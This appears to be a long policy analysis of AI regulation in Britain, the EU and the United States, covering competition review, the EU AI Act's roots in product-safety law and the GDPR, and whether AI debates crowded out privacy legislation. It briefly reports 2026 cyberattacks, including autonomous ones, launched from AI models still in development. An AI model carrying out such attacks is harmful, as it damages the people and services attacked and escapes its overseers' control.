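In May 2023, a few weeks before Sunak's change of emphasis, the CMA began reviewing foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It was concerned about market power. By April 2024 it had found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few firms, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, with AI developers. It then examined several of these deals under its ordinary merger powers and blocked none. It cleared Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, and decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its powers. In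 March 2025, about fifteen months after it first asked for comments, it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

The CMA had more success with the new competition law. The CMA gave strategic market status to Google in search on 10 October 2025, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October. The search decision covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results, but not Google's Gemini chatbot. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their material out of those summaries. It was applying to AI a power that Parliament had designed for older search and app markets.

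Pressure on the CMA has come mostly from the government's wish for economic growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business, and they asked regulators to do more for growth. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a Competition Reform Bill meant to make the CMA's investigations faster and more predictable and to reduce burdens on business. The bill could strengthen enforcement by speeding up investigations, or weaken it by reducing those burdens. Neither aim depends on concern about AI risk, and the bill would apply far beyond technology.

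### The AI bill that never came

A law on AI itself has stalled longer than any of Britain's other digital proposals since 2023. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it listed no bill to do so. Some 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece, criticised the continued lack of a bill or consultation. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced 37 bills, but IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* found no mention of one on AI. Given the number of other bills announced, lack of room is a poor explanation for the omission.

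Pressure for a law rose after the agent incidents of autumn 2026. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill," and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a global code through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to see models before release. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model's release.

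Before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for Government (2023) asked whether Britain could lead a global position without having worked out its own, though it also expected the summit to help ministers prioritize domestic rules. Three years later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers still planned to seek international agreement before introducing a British law.

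Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave two reasons for not passing a British AI law. He said it would have limited effect because American and Chinese companies develop the leading models, and that Britain could lose access to those models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, notes that his remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. The government gave more weight to keeping access to AI than to these new concerns about its risks.

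*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the delays there, but the higher EU figure gives Reynolds's worry some support.

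On 19 October, ministers sought narrower powers by proposing an amendment to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services from attack. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding AI security incidents and preventing repeats. Smith reads it more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models if, say, an energy company relies on them. Smith opposes the amendment, and also objects that ministers proposed it at the last stage for substantial changes, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

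## How much of AI law is built from earlier law?

Britain put its new power over chatbots inside the Online Safety Act. The EU wrote a separate AI Act, but the drafters took most of its mechanisms from existing laws. Estimates of how much they took, and from which laws, depend on what counts as evidence. A passage that names its source is good evidence, and so is a clause that lawmakers added after a regulator asked for it. A shared phrase is weaker evidence, because the two laws may be otherwise unrelated.

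### Toys, elevators and AI

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes the EU's AI Act as product safety legislation "at heart." In 2018, when the GDPR had just begun to apply, the European Commission had no plans for a law on AI. Smuha recounts that an expert group then pointed out gaps in existing law, campaigners asked for binding rules and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a draft of the Act in April 2021.

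The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start that explain its purpose, confirm this origin. Recital 9 names the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for product safety, as the model for the rules on high-risk AI. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that this framework also governs toys and elevators. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product meets a list of safety requirements. For some products, an outside body does the assessment. The manufacturer then puts the letters "CE" on the product and can sell it anywhere in the EU. If the product later proves dangerous, national market surveillance authorities can order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall it.

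The AI Act applies the same steps to high-risk AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to technical standards, which two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. Authorities presume that a provider who follows the official standards complies with the law, as they do for other products.

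### Looking for the GDPR

The product-safety framework has few rights for individuals and no data protection authorities, so it can't explain the whole Act. Papakonstantinou and De Hert argued in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022) that EU lawmakers were imitating the GDPR whenever they regulated technology, and named this habit "GDPR mimesis." To count as an example, a law must resemble the GDPR in its defined actors, its principles and duties, and its system of authorities.

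By this test the Digital Services Act (DSA) only partly imitates the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it has national coordinators and a European board, but its definitions and duties build on an older law, the e-Commerce Directive. Papakonstantinou and De Hert thought the draft AI Act met the test in full. Its "providers" resembled the GDPR's controllers, who decide how to use personal data, and its "users" resembled the people whose data the controllers use. It also included a principle of accountability, a register of AI systems, mandatory EU representatives for foreign companies, and national authorities that a European board would coordinate.

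Part of this list fits product safety law just as well. Importers and distributors, whom Papakonstantinou and De Hert compare to intermediaries under the GDPR, are standard in product law, as is the declaration of conformity. Medical device makers outside the EU already had to appoint a representative there. Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede the outward likeness to product law, but reply that product law has no accountability principle and nothing like the European AI Board. The system of authorities is therefore their best evidence.

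Lawmakers later added two clauses with a much clearer link to data protection. Kaminski and Selbst trace them to the EU's data protection regulators, who complained in a joint opinion that the draft overlooked the people AI affects. The regulators asked for a right to an explanation of AI decisions, which Article 86 now provides. They also pointed out that the organization using a system, not only its developer, sometimes has to assess the risks.

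Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must identify who might be harmed and how, and plan what to do if harm occurs. The GDPR already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, and Article 27 lets an organization build on one it has already done.

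The origin of two other features is harder to establish:

- **Reach beyond the EU.** The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, as any product law would. It also covers those that only supply a system's output for use there, which is closer to the GDPR.
- **Fines.** The AI Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the GDPR's is €20 million or 4%. The wording is nearly identical. But EU competition law has had fines of up to 10% of turnover since 1962, and the GDPR itself refers to competition law to define the "undertaking" that pays.

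Where the AI Act does copy the GDPR, its version can be weaker. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection authority and sue it if dissatisfied. Kaminski and Selbst note that the AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, which handles the complaint as part of its ordinary work, but gives them no right to sue the company. Papakonstantinou and De Hert had similarly warned that a new agency without the power to hear complaints and fine offenders would disappoint Europeans, who have come to expect both under the GDPR.

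### "Systemic risk" in two laws

Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill when ChatGPT appeared. Instead of rewriting it, they added a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Conformity assessment doesn't apply to these models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, much like those of the largest platforms under the DSA.

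| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Very large online platforms and search engines | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Main threshold | More than 45 million monthly users in the EU | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training |
| What the threshold measures | Reach | Capability, estimated from computing power |
| Finding risks | Yearly assessment of systemic risks | Model evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
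| Reducing risks | Required | Required |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Serious incidents | No general duty to report | Provider must report them |
| Enforcer | European Commission | AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two schemes share a name, and both require the largest actors to look for dangers and reduce them. But the DSA defines the dangers by listing kinds of harm, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, while the AI Act ties systemic risk to what the most advanced models can do. Kaminski and Selbst think the drafters adapted concepts from elsewhere in the AI Act, and they don't identify the DSA as the source.

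The computing threshold more closely resembles one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued about six weeks before EU negotiators settled the AI Act. The American threshold was ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. By May 2025, according to figures Kaminski and Selbst cite, about 20 models had passed the European threshold and one had passed the American one. The AI Act treats its threshold as a presumption, and the Commission can adjust the threshold as models grow.

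The AI Act shares a threshold with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which suggests a link with the EU's platform laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model below the computing threshold poses systemic risk, partly because of its reach. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The DMA uses 10,000 business users as one of its tests for a gatekeeper. The matching figure is better evidence of borrowing than a common phrase like "systemic risk," although 10,000 is a round number and the match could be a coincidence.

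The AI Act also refers to the DSA directly. Under recital 118 of the 2024 text, AI models built into very large platforms or search engines fall under the DSA's risk-management rules. The Act presumes that these models meet its own corresponding duties unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, tied the two laws more closely. The Commission now supervises an AI system under both laws if the system is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the starting point for examining such a system. The AI Act has therefore relied on the DSA's procedures from the start for AI inside the largest platforms and search engines,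 while models offered outside them fall under the Act's own duties, which only resemble the DSA's.

Similarities also come from a general European habit of regulating by risk. In *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper on the draft Act, Dunn and De Gregorio observe that this approach has become typical of EU digital policy but varies greatly from law to law. The GDPR mostly leaves each organization to judge how risky its use of data is. The AI Act itself sorts uses of AI into banned, high-risk and other categories. The DSA selects companies by size, and they then assess their own risks. All three laws regulate by risk, but that alone doesn't show that one was the model for the others.

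### One chatbot, three laws

The three laws can apply to the same product. Imagine an American company offers Europeans a chatbot that answers questions and searches the web. The chatbot has 50 million monthly users in the EU, and the company trained the underlying model itself, using more than 10²⁵ operations. These are the company's main duties, assuming the chatbot's search function counts as an online search engine under the DSA.

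| Subject | GDPR | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Have a legal basis for using personal data; respond to requests to see, correct or delete it | No specific duty | Respect copyright owners' opt-outs; publish a summary of the training data |
| Risks | Assess uses of personal data that are likely to put people at high risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; pay for a yearly audit | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks |
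| What users must be told | How the company uses their data | The terms of service, with a short summary | That they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Generated content | Personal data in answers should be accurate | Reduce systemic risks from illegal content | Mark it as AI-generated in a form that machines can read |
| Security and incidents | Protect personal data; report breaches, normally within 72 hours | No general duty to report | Protect the model from attack; report serious incidents |
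| Supervisor | National data protection authorities | European Commission | AI Office |

The overlap is greatest in risk assessment. If the chatbot could reveal people's medical histories, that danger belongs in the GDPR assessment and may also belong in those for the DSA and the AI Act. The company could reuse much of the evidence, but it would have to assess the risk to people whose data it holds under the GDPR, the large-scale effects of the service under the DSA, and the capabilities of the model under the AI Act.

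Incident reports can overlap too. If hackers steal both users' conversations and the model, the company may have to tell a data protection authority about the conversations and the AI Office about the model. The rules on training data overlap less than one might expect, because the GDPR protects the people described in a text and the AI Act's copyright duties protect its rights holder.

The DSA column is the least certain. A chatbot that only writes replies from its training data may be neither a platform nor a search engine, in which case that column would not apply. Britain's Online Safety Act had the same kind of gap. The 2026 amendments, however, assume that some AI systems can qualify as very large platforms or search engines.

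Kaminski and Selbst explain that a business counts as the provider of a general AI system if it substantially modifies the system for a high-risk use. An employer who adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore have to meet the product-safety requirements, and would also be responsible for the applicants' data under the GDPR.

Lawmakers have reduced some of the duplication between the DSA and the AI Act. The company may be able to rely on the presumption in recital 118 of the AI Act for some of its risk duties, because its model is part of a very large search engine. The Commission enforces both laws against this company, and officials are supposed to take a fine under one into account when setting a fine under the other. But information gathered under one law can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The GDPR remains separate, because recital 10 of the AI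 Act leaves data protection law and its authorities' powers unchanged.

Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, conclude that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity. Papakonstantinou and De Hert had predicted this complexity, reasoning that a company might need a different legal title and a different regulator under each law.

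### American borrowing from privacy and consumer law

American AI laws also borrow, but mostly from state law and from the general powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 requires companies to assess uses of personal data that carry a heightened risk of harm, including some kinds of profiling. Robert Rodriguez, a state senator who sponsored that law, also sponsored the Colorado AI Act three years later.

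The AI Act covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. As enacted in 2024, it required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses using a system had to assess it yearly and after substantial changes. They also had to tell people they were using it, explain decisions that went against them, and let them appeal, to a human if feasible.

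Several parts of Colorado's AI Act refer to older laws. The required notice had to tell consumers about their right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of profiling. A business could reuse an assessment it had done for another law if it was similar enough. A violation was an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection statute, and only the attorney general could enforce the act. The terms "high-risk" and "deployer" also appear in the EU AI Act, but Colorado's act doesn't name the EU as their source. Reusing earlier law didn't make the act easy to put into effect, and in 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

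The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied its decades-old power over unfair and deceptive practices to AI. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of deceiving users about facial recognition, and made the company delete the algorithms it had developed from their photos. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer.

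A practice is unfair if it causes serious injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC applied this standard in 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

These cases needed no AI law, but the older law behind them has limits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main route to getting consumers' money back through the courts. It can order a company to change only after finding a violation, so it can't require every developer to test models before release. How it uses its power also depends on who runs it. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under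 new leadership and after the Trump administration had told it to review such orders, it canceled the order, saying it burdened AI innovation.

### A self-regulator modeled on finance

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that examines and disciplines American securities brokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

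FINRA appeals to the industry because it combines technical knowledge with some distance from government. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the proposal copies only one part of financial regulation. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees its work. Federal courts treat that oversight as essential to FINRA's legitimacy. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI version would have no comparable laws to enforce and no agency like the SEC to oversee it.

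There are also doubts about FINRA itself. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, would accept self-regulation as a small part of a broader system. Neither objection rules out a similar body for AI if Congress first passed safety rules and gave an agency the power to supervise that body.

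States have already adopted something less ambitious. Illinois will soon require developers of the most advanced models to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organizations that check AI risks. California's plan resembles the EU's product-safety system, in which governments approve private bodies to assess whether products meet legal requirements, though Ramzanali and Lenhart don't suggest that the state copied it. California and New York also make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. State data-breach laws already required a similar kind of reporting, but the safety-framework requirement grew out of AI companies' own voluntary policies.

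### Does product safety law suit AI?

Kaminski and Selbst argue that the EU's framework was designed around a tool that one company makes and another uses for a particular purpose. An elevator maker can foresee most of what its customers will do with its product, but the developer of a general model can't, because the same model may write poems and screen tenants. Product law also measures risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which works better for injuries than for losses of privacy or free speech. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between them.

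The timing of the checks is a separate problem, because product law mostly applies when something reaches the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before then. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that the cyberattacks of summer 2026, including the one on Hugging Face, came from models that companies were still developing and testing. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of safety protocols for AI research itself. Such rules would be closer to those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens than to toy safety rules.

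Defenders of the AI Act can answer some of this criticism. Its drafters saw that general models fit the product framework badly, so they gave these models separate duties and a central regulator. The Act also isn't the only law protecting rights, since the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Act for ignoring the benefits of AI and relying on little evidence, but proposes to correct it through guidelines, codes of practice and standards instead of a new law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that certifying respect for fundamental rights is much less developed than certifying physical safety, and recommends that regulators learn quickly as they apply the Act.

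None of these replies deals with the gap before release. They also rely on the other EU laws around the Act, which is a problem for countries that want to copy it. *Brussels Side-Effect* argues that the Act's product-safety design gives limited protection to fundamental rights, so its international influence could undermine the EU's aim of spreading its values. A country that adopted the AI Act without anything like the GDPR would get the CE mark and the paperwork, but much less protection for individuals. Ramzanali and Lenhart make much the same complaint about a FINRA without an SEC.

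The early record on high-risk systems is poor. According to the 2026 amendments, standards were late and member states were slow to set up their systems for conformity assessment, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Reusing product law saved the EU from having to invent a procedure, but it left engineers most of the technical work, such as agreeing on how to measure bias or human oversight. The delay is a fair criticism of the design, though a wholly new law would have needed standards too.

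### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue more broadly against reusing earlier law in the United States. They define "regulatory debt" as what builds up when governments stretch laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. The term is modeled on "technical debt" in programming, where quick patches to software make every new feature harder to add later.

In one example from June 2026, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models. Around the same time, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Export controls let the government act immediately, but other companies couldn't learn from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

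Ramzanali and Lenhart trace gaps in AI regulation to Congress's failure to pass broad rules for older technology markets. Companies train AI models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on a few firms' cloud services, and offer them through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart think laws for a handful of advanced AI developers may be necessary now but would leave concentrated markets and corporate surveillance in place. They want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

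Ramzanali and Lenhart come close to a claim of crowding out, since they imply that Congress could pass a narrow AI law and treat it as enough. They don't show that this has happened. By December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general law on advanced AI nor a comprehensive privacy law, so there was no AI law of that kind to take the place of a privacy law.

Their proposal also faces the problem that produced the debt, which is that Congress couldn't agree on privacy in years of trying. It would now have to agree on privacy, competition and AI safety in one statute. Supporters of a narrow bill can reply that a catastrophe may happen before Congress agrees on all three. The FTC's record supports both sides. Its old statute let it act against Everalbum and Rite Aid years before Congress had an AI law to vote on, but gave it no power to set safety tests.

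The EU is a partial test of the debt argument because it already has most of the laws that Ramzanali and Lenhart want for the United States. Those laws let the AI Act leave personal data to the GDPR, and let the Commission start from the DSA's risk assessments when an AI system is part of a very large platform. But they didn't prevent late standards or the gap before release, and they created overlap problems that American companies mostly don't have at home. The debt argument is therefore more convincing about privacy and market power, where American regulators lack basic statutes, than about the safety of advanced models, where neither the EU nor the United States had much earlier law to reuse.

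## Did AI push aside privacy legislation?

The best evidence that AI crowded out privacy law comes from American state legislatures in 2025. Fourteen states passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 none did, while the number of state AI laws passed rose by about half.

The table uses the count from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The numbers through 2025 come from Fazlioglu (2025), *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, and those for 2026 from LaCasse, *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*.

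| Year | New laws | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | California | 1 |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | None | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | Colorado, Virginia | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | Connecticut, Utah | 5 |
| 2023 | 7 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 12 |
| 2024 | 7 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | None | 19 |
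| 2026 | 4 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | 23 |

Some counts are one higher. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24 because it includes Florida, whose law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and a large advertising, smart-speaker or app-store business.

### Why no state acted in 2025

Others shared Bloomberg Law's view that AI was a big reason for the lull. Nathan Lindfors of Engine, a research group that serves startups, told a reporter that AI was taking up much of "the oxygen in the room." The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, reviewing the year for TeachPrivacy, wrote that AI "dominated everything."

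State legislators still worked on privacy. In 49 states and Washington, DC, they considered more than 800 consumer privacy bills that year, and at least 30 states passed laws, according to StateScoop's *AI discourse hasn’t totally eclipsed data-privacy efforts, as some had worried* (2025). Foley (2026), in *The Proliferation Everyone Expected Didn’t Happen*, found proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in at least 13 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* (2025) lists eight states where a comprehensive bill got a floor vote or moved to the second chamber.

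Francis and Stauss (2025) report in *Retrospective* that three of those bills, in Alabama, Georgia and Oklahoma, failed at the final steps. AI bills could still have deprived these three of their last chance at a floor vote, but none of these writers names a state whose leaders set aside a privacy bill to take up an AI bill.

Opposition to particular bills is better documented. In Washington state, business groups fought a bill that would have let consumers sue companies. The Washington Retail Association called it "deeply flawed," and it never got out of committee. Consumer advocates attacked other bills for being too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave Georgia's bill an F and joined Consumer Reports in criticizing Oklahoma's. Foley thinks these reviews helped defeat both bills. A sponsor who adds a right to sue loses business support, and one who leaves it out may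 lose the advocates. States faced that dilemma before ChatGPT and would have faced it in 2025 without AI bills.

Francis and Stauss also suggest that the states most willing to pass a privacy law had already done so. Foley adds that large companies often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which gives the remaining states less reason to act. These explanations would fit a gradual decline better than a drop from seven laws to none, and they do not by themselves explain why four states acted a year later.

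Chance may partly explain a year with no new laws. From 2021 to 2026, states passed 22 comprehensive privacy laws, or about 3.7 a year. If states decided independently at that average pace, any given year would have about a 2.6% chance of no new laws, and a six-year period would have a 14% chance of including at least one such year. But states copy one another and face the same lobbyists, so years with many new laws and years with none are both more likely than this calculation implies.

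The Future of Privacy Forum points out that privacy work continued during the lull in new laws. Nine states amended their comprehensive privacy laws in 2025. Oregon, for example, banned the sale of precise location data and of personal data about anyone under 16. Texas filed the first lawsuit under a state comprehensive privacy law, over a company's handling of location data. California and Colorado wrote major new regulations. This is good evidence that AI didn't reduce interest in privacy in states that already had a law. It can't explain why Georgia or Alabama failed to pass a first one, because a state without a law has nothing to amend or enforce.

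Children's privacy may have displaced comprehensive privacy bills as much as AI did. Foley reports that legislators in several states turned from comprehensive bills to narrower ones about children, many of them aimed at app stores. In Vermont, for example, Governor Phil Scott vetoed a strict privacy bill in 2024 that included a limited right to sue, and the legislature failed to override the veto. Legislators passed a law on the design of online services for children in 2025 and did not agree on a comprehensive privacy law until 2026.

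### The states that acted in 2026

States passed four new privacy laws in 2026, which makes it harder to blame AI for the lack of any in 2025. Alabama, Oklahoma and Vermont, three of the eight states whose bills had advanced but failed in 2025, passed laws a year later. AI was still a busy subject then, and states enacted only about a tenth fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

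The privacy bills had come close to passing before President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so it is unsurprising that legislators tried again. This is a simpler explanation than crowding out, which one could still defend by arguing that the order discouraged AI bills and so freed time for privacy. Foley did expect the order to have a chilling effect.

Three of the four laws are also fairly friendly to business. Alabama's is the only comprehensive state law that doesn't require companies to assess the risks of their data use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026). Alabama's law also exempts many transfers of data for analytics and marketing, and companies with fewer than 500 employees that don't sell personal information. Oklahoma's law counts a transfer of data as a "sale" only if it is made for money, and gives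 companies 30 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Louisiana's law reaches more companies but resembles Virginia's earlier model in many other ways.

Vermont's law, by contrast, covers any company that handles the data of 35,000 residents and gives special protection to certain kinds of data, including brain data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the vetoed bill's right to sue but added a statement that they would reconsider it if the attorney general didn't get enough money to enforce the law. Vermont's two-year delay therefore looks more like a long negotiation than a loss of interest.

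In April, EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) dismissed the first two laws of the year as inadequate. EPIC had given eight of the 19 earlier state laws an F, and none an A. Counting laws therefore overstates how far privacy protection recovered in 2026. But the pattern fits the idea that the states willing to pass privacy laws did so early, since the remaining states either needed a weaker bill or, like Vermont, took years to agree on a strong one.

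### Three attempts in Congress

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 got further than any other federal privacy bill. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed, given people rights over that data and overridden most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2, although Quinlan writes that it failed to get out of committee. The full House never voted on it.

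State lawmakers and members of Congress from California opposed overriding their state's law. That September, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that the bill's protections were weaker than California's. ChatGPT appeared almost three months later, so attention to AI can't have stalled the bill. The disagreement over state law that stopped it has come back with each later attempt.

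In April 2024 the chairs of the two committees responsible for privacy, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. According to Quinlan, the bill would have overridden state law very broadly, including stronger protections such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans. In June the House committee canceled a vote on the bill after Republican leaders objected to it.

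Attention to AI was high in spring 2024 and could have crowded out privacy legislation, but the AI debate also produced support for it. In May, a bipartisan group of senators working on AI published a policy roadmap that called for strong comprehensive privacy legislation. The privacy bill had sponsors in both parties and the AI group's encouragement, but it failed because its supporters couldn't agree on its terms.

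House Republicans made the next attempt. The Energy and Commerce Committee set up a privacy working group in February 2025, which received more than 250 written submissions and consulted at least 170 organizations. On 21 April 2026 it introduced the SECURE Data Act. Another House committee wrote a companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, covering banks and other financial firms. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that House Republicans planned to take up AI after these privacy bills. If AI had been crowding out privacy in the House that spring, they would probably have planned to take up AI first.

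The SECURE Data Act would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling used in decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent before processing sensitive data. Members of a House subcommittee split along party lines at a hearing on 3 June, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). Democrats objected that the bill would override state laws. They also thought its limits on collecting data were too weak, because a company could largely set its own by writing broad purposes into its privacy policy.

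The bill's supporters weren't fully united either. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes one Republican member who wanted companies to ask people before sharing any of their data, and another who doubted that clicking "yes" on an unread policy was real consent. Democrat Kathy Castor warned that the bill would encourage the use of AI to set individual prices based on personal data. In late August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

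The most direct testimony that AI risk competed with privacy in Congress comes from September 2026, when Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at IAPP, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law that year was "vanishingly small." He cited the few legislative days left, the lack of a bipartisan bill with any momentum, and competing priorities, including catastrophic AI risk. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer interviewed for the same article, listed the economy, immigration and national security instead.

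By then, AI was plausibly competing with privacy legislation. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally handle a general privacy bill, and Thune controls the Senate's schedule as majority leader. But a privacy bill would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and House Democrats had rejected this one in June, before the autumn alarm over AI. Attention to AI risk may have removed the bill's small remaining chance of passing, but the main obstacle was Democratic opposition.

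The older privacy dispute has also held up AI legislation. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the disagreements over state law and companies' liability that sank the privacy bills will also make a bipartisan AI law difficult. In 2025 Congress tried to limit state AI laws without first settling how far it could limit state privacy laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. If Congress can't settle this dispute, it may pass neither a privacy law nor an AI law, even if it has time for both.

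### The end of the ePrivacy proposal

The EU also abandoned a major privacy bill while AI was high on the agenda. In 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace a 2002 directive on cookies and the confidentiality of electronic communications. The member states took four years to agree on a common position, and talks with the European Parliament lasted another four without a deal.

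On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. According to Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025), the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" and considered the text outdated by newer technology and legislation. The digital rights network EDRi, in *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), blamed industry lobbying and some member states.

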